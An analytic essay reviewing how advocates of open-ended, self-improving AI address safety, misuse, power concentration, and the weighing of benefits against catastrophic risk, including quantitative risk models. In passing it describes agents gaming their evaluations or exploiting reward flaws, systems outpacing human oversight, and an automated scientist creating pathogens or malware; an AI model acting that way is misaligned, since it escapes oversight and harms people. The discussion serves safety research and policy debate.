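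Controlling an open-ended search presumably slows its progress. Ecoffet and colleagues imagined two societies trying to develop the same technology. One shares every scientific finding, including better ways to make weapons. The other lets a central agency decide what scientists study and whom they tell, and makes little progress. They didn't know where between these extremes a search should fall. Sheth and colleagues go further and propose a trilemma between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They illustrate this but don't prove it, and "necessarily" seems too strong, because a wasteful system could improve on all three at once.

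*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a narrower trilemma from an earlier study, and this one does have a formal argument. Under that study's assumptions, a system can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. The survey treats this as a design constraint, not a universal law. According to the survey, it is also an open question whether repeatedly selecting for usefulness makes agents less safe when nobody is attacking them.

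### The experiments proposed in 2020

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a research agenda much more specific than the remedies Clune had offered the year before. They wanted researchers to study control in small, low-stakes systems before the problem became urgent.

To measure how much a search's outcome depends on luck, researchers run the search for a fixed period, copy its complete state, and continue the copies separately with different random seeds. Testing one copy's agents helps people predict how the others will behave only if the copies end up with similar agents. Biologists already had similar tools. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, researchers using the digital evolution program Avida saved every host and parasite genotype at intervals of 1,000 updates, then evolved hosts against frozen or replayed parasites.

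Forking is a good way to learn whether results are broadly repeatable, but ruling out rare disasters takes many copies. If none of 20 copies produces a dangerous agent, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

A second proposal tests whether anyone can steer the search by changing what it rewards. Researchers would give a controller program an exact statement of the ideal objective and train it to choose explicit incentives that lead the search to agents meeting that objective. The test deliberately sets aside the problem of putting human intentions into code, so a failure would suggest that even a perfectly stated objective isn't enough to steer the search. The difficulty is that judging a single choice of incentives may take an entire run. A cruder version would vary the selection pressures and other settings widely to look for any that reliably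 change the result.

People could also take part in the selection by choosing which agents reproduce, changing incentives during a run, or stopping an agent that causes trouble. Earlier work had found that human input can make a search more efficient, and Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether it could also make what the search produces safer. Because people are slow and expensive, they suggested training a model of human preferences to make most of the choices. But this model would be another explicit incentive, and a search might find agents that score well under the model without being what people want.

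#### Selective discovery

The most demanding proposal is selective discovery, where a search has to find good results without ever trying a catastrophic one. In a simple benchmark, a program would have to discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without once testing one that crashes into a wall. In a harder benchmark, researchers would give Innovation Engines, the image-generating system, a list of image types to master and a list of types it must never produce well.

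A worked example shows how strict this is. Suppose each trial independently has a 0.1% chance of a forbidden result. In 10,000 trials, the search will produce about ten such results on average, and the chance that it produces none is

$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.000045,$$

or about 0.005%. To have a 95% chance of avoiding them all, the rate per trial must be no higher than

$$1-0.95^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.0000051,$$

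which is about 1 in 195,000. A filter that screened candidates before each trial would have to catch roughly 99.5% of the forbidden ones.

If a search never stops, the chance of avoiding a forbidden result falls towards zero at any constant rate above zero. To keep that chance above zero, the rate $p_t$ has to shrink fast enough that the sum $\sum_t p_t$ stays finite. A rate proportional to $1/t$ shrinks too slowly, but one proportional to $1/t^2$ is fast enough. The filter would therefore have to keep improving indefinitely, on candidates that are new by design.

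Real trials aren't independent, because offspring resemble their parents. Forbidden results will therefore tend to cluster, so a run is more likely to avoid them entirely than the formula suggests for the same average rate. Sheth and colleagues propose using this similarity to keep exploration close to behaviours known to be safe, although this gives up some novelty. Because the benchmark lists forbidden results in advance, it can't measure how well a search avoids dangers that nobody thought to list.

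#### Two simulators

Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term failures when agents moved from a simulator to the real world. Testing this with physical robots is slow, so they suggested training agents in a simulator that needs little computing power and then testing them in a more accurate one. With POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics program. These tests would be inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they admitted that the tests would not fully represent reality.

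The proposal assumed that running an open-ended search in the real world was too expensive. That was reasonable for robots in 2020, but it doesn't hold for programs that write and run code. A coding agent's trials are already real actions on a real computer, so only the barriers people build around the search keep it from affecting the outside world right away.

The agenda also covered interpretability, the study of how a network produces its behaviour. Existing methods often needed manual analysis and suited particular architectures, whereas an open-ended search might produce new ones. The long-term aim was to analyse such new architectures automatically. To start, researchers could try existing methods on agents from current searches and see where they failed.

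These proposals are research questions, not safeguards, and Ecoffet and colleagues admitted that they offered "few confident recommendations" for making open-ended search safe. Still, several are specific enough that an outsider could check whether anyone has completed the experiment. Some later work follows the same logic. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, compares the same archive of agents under different selection rules. Such work does not establish whether researchers carried out the agenda as a whole.

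### Five risks and their remedies in 2024

When Hughes and colleagues argued that open-endedness was essential for superhuman AI, they thought a truly general open-ended system might be within reach. They described five areas of risk and called solutions to them "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system people would want to build. Few of the remedies they listed came close to meeting this high standard.

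The first area is what an open-ended AI makes and does. Besides dual-use discoveries, Hughes and colleagues worried about agents that exploit flaws in their rewards or carry the wrong goal into new settings. They described open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, and wrote that "one could hope" to use safety methods from reinforcement learning. Safe exploration keeps an agent away from damaging actions while it learns, and impact regularisation penalises the agent for side effects. Both methods existed, but mostly for agents with a defined task. It's unclear how a penalty for changing things would work in a search whose purpose is to produce something new.

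People may also stop understanding what an open-ended system produces, and so become unable to oversee it. Hughes and colleagues pointed out that such a system would no longer be learnable for humans, and so would no longer count as open-ended for them. This gives developers a reason to keep people informed, but the system could keep running even if it no longer met the definition. One remedy is automated interpretability, in which AI systems explain how other AI systems work, and early versions of this existed. The hope was that explanations would keep pace with increasingly complex artifacts, which Hughes and colleagues said would require a universal explainer. The alternative was to design systems that teach their observers. Early efforts included having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

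Even an observer who fully understands an open-ended system may be unable to guide it, because it has no single objective to adjust. People did guide such a search on the website Picbreeder, where they evolved pictures together by choosing which ones would have offspring. A complete solution would also have to bring unexpected and possibly important results to people's attention. According to Hughes and colleagues, directing a system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an open problem. Developers have a commercial reason to work on this, since an unguided search through mathematics may spend its time on obscure theorems.

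The proposals for helping society adapt were mostly statements of what ought to happen. Hughes and colleagues wanted decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly and after the fact, with mechanisms to prevent runaway feedback like the "flash crashes" of financial markets. They didn't say which institution should do this or what would trigger it. Rules made after the fact also work only for reversible harms.

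The last risk comes from combining parts that are each safe. Two systems that are each open-ended on their own might stop being open-ended when they interact, and people could then lose the ability to respond to new problems. Hughes and colleagues wrote that solutions were "still elusive". They hoped that humans and AI could form a joint system whose safety would be *anti-fragile*, meaning that it would get stronger with each failure. Aviation has become safer in roughly this way, through crash investigations. But the approach works only if people notice each failure and survive it, so it offers no protection against the kind of result that selective discovery is supposed to prevent entirely.

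## Misuse, weapons and concentrated power in the advocates' texts

Ecoffet and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues were mostly concerned with accidents, in which a system does something that nobody wanted. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also covers deliberate misuse, in which someone directs a system towards an attack. It distinguishes this from unintended damage, such as when an agent deletes files while pursuing an ordinary goal.

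Many remedies for accidents do nothing about misuse. Aligning a system with its user's wishes doesn't help if the user wants a weapon, and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is no protection if the attacker can switch it off. A developer who doesn't want to hurt anyone but knowingly accepts a risk to get ahead falls between accident and misuse.

### Deliberate harm in the technical papers

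On these topics, Clune's 2019 proposal warns only of a race to use competitive methods, in which developers would want the AI but not its harmful traits. His safety section doesn't discuss attackers, weapons, or whether the winner would have too much power. In defending his decision to publish, he said he didn't want these issues to remain "the secret knowledge of a few experts", but that concern was about access to information, not concentrated power.

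Ecoffet and colleagues mentioned biological and nuclear weapons only in their comparison of two imaginary societies, as examples of discoveries that the open society might regret sharing. The societies stand for search algorithms with more or less freedom, so the example isn't a forecast that anyone will use open-ended AI to build such weapons. The other society's central agency has a great deal of power, but the only drawback they attributed to it was slow progress. They did suggest learning from two fields that face real attackers. Security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and biodefence researchers have to balance secrecy against giving communities safety information.

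Hughes and colleagues discussed misuse in one sentence. Without direction, they wrote, the creations of an open-ended system "could be the source of dual-use dangers", meaning that people could use them for good or ill. The remedies that follow, safe exploration and impact regularisation, constrain the agent but not a person who uses its discoveries to do harm. The phrase "without direction" also seems backwards, since a malicious user would supply direction, and could do so through the same controls the paper wanted people to have for steering open-ended systems towards useful results.

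The most vivid warning is in *The AI Scientist* (2024), which Clune co-wrote about the research system of the same name. The paper warns of "significant risks of misuse", and its first example is a flood of generated papers that overwhelms peer review. It mentions only briefly that someone could explicitly deploy the system to conduct unethical research, and describes accidental harm in much more detail. If someone encouraged the system to find interesting biological materials and connected it to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out experiments, the system might create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone could intervene. The paper says this could happen without the overseer's intent. If asked for interesting new software, the system might create malware, and this example doesn't require a malicious user either.

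The remedies in the 2024 paper are labels on AI-generated papers and reviews, strict sandboxing, and research on aligning such systems. All three depend on a cooperative user, but a user who wants to pad a publication record won't add the label, and one who wants to make a toxin won't isolate the system from the laboratory.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, reported on a later version of the system. Their main text lists "unethical or dangerous experiments" last among its concerns, after others such as inflated credentials and lost jobs. They called for standards on disclosing and evaluating automated research, and for more work on safe open-ended AI. They also wrote that the same approach could extend to automated chemistry laboratories, where progress was swift. That extension could bring much of the benefit they hoped for, but it also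 resembles what made the 2024 scenario dangerous.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) warned in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that stronger coding agents could help people create harmful code as well as maintain good software. They stated that the research benefits outweigh the risks, but discouraged security-sensitive or unsandboxed use. Their planned release would leave out any component that grants elevated access to a computer and include sandboxing by default, guardrails and documentation.

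The sandbox in the released code comes closer to a concrete mitigation than anything else in the technical papers, because anyone can check the code to see whether it is there. It is still weak against an attacker, who can edit the open-source code to remove it. The companies that supply the underlying language models may be a stronger barrier, since they can cut off users who break their terms, but an attacker can avoid them by running a model on their own machines.

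In a successor system, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrite both their own code and the procedure they use to improve themselves, and they work on tasks beyond coding. The paper's safety discussion covers bias, agents that game their evaluations, and agents that evolve faster than people can oversee them. It doesn't mention misuse, although the system is more general than its predecessor. The earlier warning appeared in an ethics statement affirming a conference's code of ethics, so the difference may partly reflect each venue's requirements.

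### Weapons, power and policy in the *Science* paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) discusses deliberate harm much more fully. Clune is one of its 25 authors. The paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, covers advanced AI in general rather than open-ended search.

Bengio and colleagues warned that AI could enable large-scale criminal or terrorist activity, and that malicious actors could deliberately build harmful goals into autonomous systems. They thought it inevitable that some people would misuse AI, and wanted tools to detect and defend against influence operations, biological risks and cyberattacks. In discussing loss of control, they wrote that AI systems themselves could deploy a variety of weapons in an open conflict, including biological ones. They addressed the danger of people using AI to create weapons in their list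 of abilities to test for, which includes developing weapons and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

They were also the only ones among these authors to name concentrated power as a risk. They warned that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could entrench global inequality or facilitate automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance.

Their main policy demands were:

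- Large technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. By the paper's estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.
- Regulators should require incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and registration of the most advanced systems, and should monitor the use of supercomputers.
- Outside auditors should get on-site access to a model's internals, and permission to train it further, from the start of its development.
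- Developers should have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with claims that evidence could refute, that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. They should also be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- Governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, halt their development, restrict who has access to them and require security that can withstand state-level hackers.
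- Until the rules are complete, companies should commit to specific safety measures that they will take if specific dangerous abilities appear.

Requirements would tighten automatically as AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. Most of these demands state who should do what, and an outsider could check several of them. The timing is vaguer, and the paper doesn't set the milestones. A University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), anticipated the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, and quoted the reply that there are "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". The comparison is memorable but does little to answer the complaint. The paper answers it better by proposing to spare low-risk academic research and small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy and concentrate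 on the few most powerful systems.

This focus fits self-improving agents rather badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a standard set of programming tasks from 20% to 50% by changing the tools and instructions around an existing model, without training a new one. An auditor who had tested only the original agent would have missed most of that ability. Bengio and colleagues warned that improvements added after training can reveal abilities that tests missed, and they asked for large safety margins as a result. But monitoring supercomputers wouldn't detect a university team that rents access to a model and improves the code around it.

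The demands also do little about concentrated power. Bengio and colleagues wanted AI's benefits to be distributed fairly and its developers to integrate the values of many populations, but nothing on their list limits how much power one company or government may hold. Licences, access controls and tight security could even protect whoever is already ahead, though they may still be worth having because of the other dangers.

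### How the texts compare

Clune's 2026 essay defending his work on self-improving AI doesn't mention misuse, weapons or concentrated power. He acknowledges "tremendous risks" in general and cites the *Science* paper as a call to prioritise safety, without repeating its warnings. His closest remark is that society needs to "completely rethink resource allocation" so that the least well-off benefit, which concerns who gets the proceeds rather than who controls the technology. The omission is notable because the essay also explains why he co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, so who would control it is a fairly pressing question.

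The table covers the main texts, including their safety and ethics sections.

| Text | Deliberate misuse | Concentrated power | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clune's 2019 proposal | Developers who knowingly take risks; no attackers | Not named | Safety research and unspecified precautions |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Weapons, in a metaphor | Not named | Study biodefence and the disclosure of software flaws |
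| Bengio and colleagues | Crime, terrorism, pathogens, cyberattacks | Named | Audits, liability, licensing and safety spending; no limit on power |
| Hughes and colleagues | One sentence on dual use | Not named | None aimed at misuse |
| *The AI Scientist* | Unethical research, swamped peer review | Not named | Labels, sandboxing, alignment research |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful code | Not named | Default sandbox, guardrails, documentation |
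| *Hyperagents* | Not named | Not named | None for either danger |
| Yamada and colleagues | Unethical or dangerous experiments, in one clause | Not named | Disclosure standards, more safety research |
| Clune's 2026 essay | Not named | Not named | A general promise to prioritise safety |

Some of this difference is reasonable, since a technical paper about a coding agent does not need to include a theory of government. But the safety discussions in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper and *Hyperagents* both cite the *Science* paper, and neither applies that paper's demands to the system it describes. For instance, neither includes a test of whether the evolved agents had become better at breaking into computers, or a commitment to stop if they had.

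### How self-improvement could concentrate power

The *Science* paper contains most of the steps by which self-improving AI could concentrate power, though none of these texts sets out the full process. AI already speeds up AI research by helping to automate programming, data collection and chip design. Only a few organisations can use this help to build the most powerful systems, because those systems need billion-dollar supercomputers. Once these organisations have built a better model, they can copy it millions of times to create a much larger workforce. Surveillance and warfare have usually required many people who could refuse to take part, and a workforce of obedient copies would remove that check.

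*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the feedback loop in which better AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. This could lead to an "explosive" transition from human-level to superhuman AI, particularly if the systems improve themselves without human involvement. The paper identifies three routes to improvement: changes to a system's own code and design, data, and dividing work among many agents. Dividing the work would probably favour whoever can afford to run the most agents.

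A feedback loop doesn't necessarily turn a small lead into dominance, however. Let $x$ be a developer's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=c\,x^{p},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $p$ measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. A rival follows the same path, but a time $\tau$ later. If $p=1$, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor of $e^{c\tau}$. With capability doubling every year and a six-month lead, that factor is about 1.41, however long the race continues. If $p$ is above 1, the factor grows without limit. If $p$ is below 1, it shrinks towards 1, and the lead gradually stops mattering.

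None of the advocates' texts estimates $p$, but *Hyperagents* includes a small relevant experiment. Some agents began with improvement skills learned on other tasks, and others started from scratch. After 200 rounds of grading answers to mathematics problems, the first group scored 0.640 and the second 0.610. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the head start had mostly disappeared. But the underlying language model never changed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so the result is weak evidence about a company that uses each model to train the next.

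### Whether cheap and open systems would spread it

The main counter-argument is that these systems are cheap and often public, so their benefits will spread. In one set of experiments with the 2024 AI Scientist, DeepSeek Coder turned 52 ideas into 23 completed papers for about $10, or roughly 43 cents a paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 20 papers for about $250, or $12.50 each. An automated reviewer gave DeepSeek Coder's papers an average score of 3.21 and Claude's 4.05. The quality was poor enough that the developers advised against taking the results at face value, but almost anyone could afford to produce them.

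Improvements can also be easy to copy. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on its main set of tasks took about two weeks and was expensive. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the resulting agent's code with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent using that model. Because they planned to release the code, anyone with access to a suitable model could get the improvement without paying for the search.

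This argument works better for the code around a model than for the model itself. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* ran on models that belonged to companies, which can raise prices, withdraw access or keep their best models for themselves. Zhang and colleagues left retraining models to future work, partly because it requires so much computation. If the strongest feedback comes from training better models, freely available agent code won't stop power from concentrating among the few who can afford that training.

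Spreading the technology also makes misuse easier. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI scientists connected to automated laboratories could let untrusted users get past the bottlenecks that limit dangerous biology. The advocates who release their code don't discuss this trade-off between misuse and concentrated power.

The right balance probably depends on the capability. Wide access is a reasonable protection against abuses that require control of a whole society, such as mass surveillance, but a bad one against a pathogen that a single person could release. For pathogens, controlling the laboratory may be more practical than controlling the AI. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes mandatory checks before an experiment runs. The checks would compare an ordered genetic sequence with known pathogens and also predict the structure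 and function of what it produces, because the comparison alone could miss a threat that resembles none of them. Unlike a default sandbox, these checks would not depend on the user's good intentions.

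## The benefits claimed and how they were weighed against the risks

Advocates accept these dangers for the sake of several different benefits. A modest research project could deliver some of them, while others require a superintelligence that works and does what people want. Benefits that could arrive early, without a superintelligence, don't justify taking the largest risks.

### What the advocates hope to gain

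Clune argued in 2019 that AI-GAs were worth pursuing even if they weren't the fastest path to general AI, largely because they would help to explain intelligence. They might show which conditions intelligence requires, how likely it is to emerge under those conditions, and how often general intelligence follows narrow intelligence. Life on Earth is the only example anyone has studied, and he quoted the biologist John Maynard Smith: "we cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide us with a second". Researchers could learn some of this from searches that fall far short of general AI. But to learn how often general intelligence emerges, they would have to create it repeatedly, and each success would carry the dangers Clune described.

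He also expected the research to produce useful techniques along the way, and wrote that it would be valuable even if an AI-GA proved impossible. Some of these techniques already existed. Quality-diversity algorithms, which look for the best solution of each of many types, had helped robots adapt to serious damage within one or two minutes. Generative Teaching Networks, which generate training data, had trained a network to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than real examples did. These were laboratory results, but they didn't require anything close to general intelligence.

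Most of the advocates cite faster science as a benefit. Hughes and colleagues hoped that open-ended foundation models would speed up scientific and technological breakthroughs, enhance human creativity and expand knowledge across many fields. In the 2026 UBC Computer Science announcement *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, Clune imagined communities of AI scientists, with each discovery building on earlier ones. His co-author Shengran Hu said one of the most exciting prospects was that the AI Scientist might use its discoveries to get better at making more. The prospect that excited Hu is recursive self-improvement, which is close to the runaway process that Clune had described in 2019 as the largest ethical concern.

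Some advocates also argue that open-endedness could make AI safer. Hughes and colleagues wrote that humanity will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies keep developing norms and institutions to govern capable people. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), an investor's newsletter, Hughes added in a 2025 talk that people aren't afraid of raising children, because education and institutions shape how they turn out. But children grow up slowly, share human biology and can't copy themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI. Clune makes the more practical argument that automated searches can find weaknesses in existing models.

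### From curiosity to cures

The 2019 paper hardly mentions disease, poverty or climate. Clune wrote that general AI would transform every part of society, but didn't describe how people's lives would improve. He mentioned a new disease only as an example of a problem that a good learner could grasp from a few cases. He used clean energy to illustrate why directed search fails, since someone who set out centuries ago to cut carbon emissions step by step would never have arrived at nuclear power.

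In his 2026 essay, Clune starts with the suffering of parents who lose children to leukemia, people who watch their own parents decline with Alzheimer's, and others who lack healthy food, clean water or education. He also cites mass extinction and climate change. He thinks superintelligence could "alleviate, if not eliminate" these tragedies by curing all diseases, creating abundance without further damage to the planet and giving everyone a nearly free personal education. He also hopes people will use it to explore the stars. He no longer gives understanding the origins of intelligence as a reason.

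The difference in emphasis may reflect the audience rather than a change of mind. The 2019 paper addressed machine-learning researchers, who might well find the science exciting, whereas the essay answers people who ask why he co-founded a company to build something dangerous. But the new emphasis alters the argument in two ways.

The new benefits are much larger, and nearly all of them depend on a superintelligence that people can direct. Clune argued for open-ended search on the grounds that aiming directly at an ambitious goal often fails. A list of specific goals, such as curing leukemia, therefore assumes that the search will produce a general intelligence that then works on whatever people ask, and the cures may never come if people can't control it.

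Second, the benefits aren't specific to self-improving AI, since a well-behaved superintelligence that engineers built by hand could cure the same diseases. The only added benefit of the self-improving route is delivering the cures sooner or more reliably. Clune framed this correctly in 2019, when he counted only the benefits of getting general AI *faster*. In his 2026 essay, he weighs the whole benefit of superintelligence against the risks. This is too generous, particularly since he also believes that humanity will build self-improving AI with or without him.

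### Verdicts without estimates

Neither text gives an estimate of the size of the benefits, the probability of disaster or the time that Clune's route would save. In the 2019 paper he gives only his conclusion, and in the 2026 essay he says the technology is likely to be "massively net beneficial".

The word "likely" makes it hard to weigh benefits against risks, because a technology with an 80% chance of going well is likely to be beneficial even if the other 20% is human extinction. Most people would want to stop and think at those odds. Clune presumably has much better odds in mind, but the essay doesn't rule these out.

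Zhang and colleagues reached a similar verdict, but only about their own research on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hughes and colleagues were more careful. They expected "tremendous positive impact" from open-ended foundation models if people develop them responsibly, but said that a powerful system with the safety problems they listed would not be beneficial. Their position leaves open what developers should do while those problems remain unsolved.

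### Two uses of small odds

The 2019 paper does contain two small probabilities, and Clune drew quite different conclusions from them. Even someone who gives AI-GAs only a 1–5% chance of being the first path to general AI, he argued, should want society to put corresponding resources into them, provided that the benefits outweigh the risks. The other figure comes from an analogy. If there were a 1% chance that a civilisation-ending asteroid could hit Earth within a decade or a century, people would be foolish not to begin discussing how to track and stop it. (The 1% describes the asteroid. Clune never said that AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.)

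Clune argued that a small chance of success was enough to justify funding AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), but treated a small chance of catastrophe as a reason to discuss the risks. An innocent explanation is that he expected many colleagues to dismiss the dangers as fantasy and was trying to get them to talk at all. He also called for investment in safety research, but his rule for how much to spend on AI-GAs had no equivalent for making them safe.

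In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford University calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Clune himself moved some way toward this view when he co-wrote the *Science* paper demanding safety spending.

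### What a weighing needs

Someone weighing a faster path needs to know at least how many years it saves, how much risk it adds, how much a catastrophe would destroy, and how far into the future to count. A simple model combines these four factors.

Suppose that two paths lead to the same benefits, and that the faster one arrives five years earlier. The faster path also carries a probability $p$ of an immediate catastrophe that destroys everything, and the slower path carries none. Count $H$ years, starting when the faster path would deliver. Every year with the benefits has the same value, and years without them have no value. The faster path is then worth $(1-p)H$ on average and the slower one $H-5$, so they are equally good when

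$$p=\frac{5}{H}.$$

The break-even risk is 5% over a 100-year horizon and 0.05% over 10,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next century could therefore accept a hundred times as much added risk as someone who looks 10,000 years ahead, even if they agree about everything else.

Several of the assumptions matter:

- Giving no value to life without the benefits favours speed. If a year with them is worth $k$ times a year without, the break-even risk is $\frac{5}{H}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$. When the benefits make life twice as good, it falls to 2.5% and 0.025%.
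- The model doesn't discount the future. Discounting it by 1% a year has about the same effect as a 100-year horizon, however long the future lasts.
- Nothing else can go wrong during the wait. Suppose instead that other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying everything, and that superintelligence would remove them. Waiting five years then costs about 0.5% of the future in addition, which raises the 10,000-year break-even from 0.05% to about 0.55%.

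The last point helps the advocates only if superintelligence would remove those dangers. Over much longer horizons, risk outweighs speed in the basic model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made this argument about delays in settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can affect the timing of settlement by years or decades, so reducing the risk of losing everything matters more than arriving early. Over a billion years, the break-even risk for a five-year gain is one in 200 million.

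### How much risk could growth and health justify?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a more realistic model, in which extra consumption adds less to wellbeing as people get richer. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly this benefit shrinks. At $\gamma=1$ (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

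In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. The decision depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption,

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c},$$

where $u(c)$ is the wellbeing that consumption $c$ provides. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose. Society should keep running the AI until $v$ reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here.

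At $\gamma=1$, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone has died. At $\gamma=2$, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the value of life at which society should stop falls to 5. The value of life is already above that, so society shouldn't start. Jones says that he made up both risk figures for illustration, but a difference of one percentage point can determine whether society should start at all, and nobody knows how to measure a difference that small.

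In his second model, the risk occurs only once, when people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, compared with never adopting AI.

| What AI delivers | $\gamma=1.01$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

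If wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk of extinction. Halving the death rate raises it a great deal, because the gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life. Of the benefits Clune lists, cures therefore justify much more risk than abundance, which does little for people who are already comfortable. Abundance could matter much more to people without enough food or clean water. Jones notes that the poor gain more from each extra unit of consumption, so they would be more willing to accept the risk.

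These figures are too high for Clune's decision because they compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, while he is choosing between a faster and a slower path. With $\gamma=2$ and the same settings, Jones's equations can also be applied to a choice between adopting AI now and adopting it five years later without any risk. The acceptable risk of adopting it now then falls from 4.9% to about 0.9% if AI brings only growth, and from 29% to about 3.1% if it also halves the death rate.

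The difference is even larger for people who care more about the future. When Jones lowers the discount rate, a technology that brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate justifies a 91% risk of extinction if the alternative is a permanently higher death rate. If the alternative is a five-year wait, the acceptable risk is about 2.5%.

Jones leaves out safety spending that could reduce the risk, and acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards, so they would accept less risk than the table allows.

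### The cost of delay

The best reply on the advocates' behalf is that delay also leads to deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this argument much further than Clune does. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 310 million over five years, which is nearly 4% of everyone alive. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

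His simplest model compares 40 more years of life, roughly the current average, with the 1,400 years that people could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400>40,$$

which holds for any risk of universal death $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is about 33%.

This is again a choice between now and never. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, some delay often becomes worthwhile. The best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

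The timing models overstate the harm of delay because they spread deaths evenly, so that one person in 40 dies each year. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the population a year, because most people are not yet old. Over five years, the models imply that about 12% of people die, roughly three times the real figure. The argument still holds after this correction, since 310 million deaths over five years is an enormous loss, but it justifies less added risk for a short gain in time.

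The larger limitation is that Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. Future generations would lose everything in an extinction and relatively little from a delay, as he argued in 2003. Averages also don't show who is harmed. By the 97% calculation, it would be worth killing nearly everyone today so that the remaining few could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't imply particular policies.

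His preferred strategy also fits AI-GAs poorly. In many scenarios, he wants developers to reach general AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because safety research should go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. That requires them to notice when they have built it and to keep it contained while they test it. Clune warned in 2019 that developers using an AI-GA might not notice in time. They therefore can't count on the pause or on the safety gains that make speed attractive.

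### What has arrived so far

Some of the smaller benefits are arriving. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with the help of language models, improved on a 1969 method for multiplying matrices, one of the results that Air Street Press cites as signs of progress. The new method multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications instead of 49, a real but narrow advance on a problem that people had studied for decades. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a larger gain, more than doubling its programming score, but that score measures performance on a benchmark, not how much useful software anyone has written with the system. Both results support Clune's 2019 prediction of useful techniques along the way.

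The evidence for faster science is more mixed. One of the AI Scientist's papers passed peer review at a workshop, and *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. In its announcement, UBC Computer Science says the system's papers improve with better underlying models or more computing power, so their quality should keep rising. Clune said the work marks "the dawn of a new chapter in human history", in which AI scientists radically accelerate progress. But the department also acknowledges in the announcement that the system works only in computer science, sometimes produces underdeveloped ideas and gets some citations wrong. A better test of acceleration would be whether other researchers use the system's findings, and the announcement gives no figures on that.

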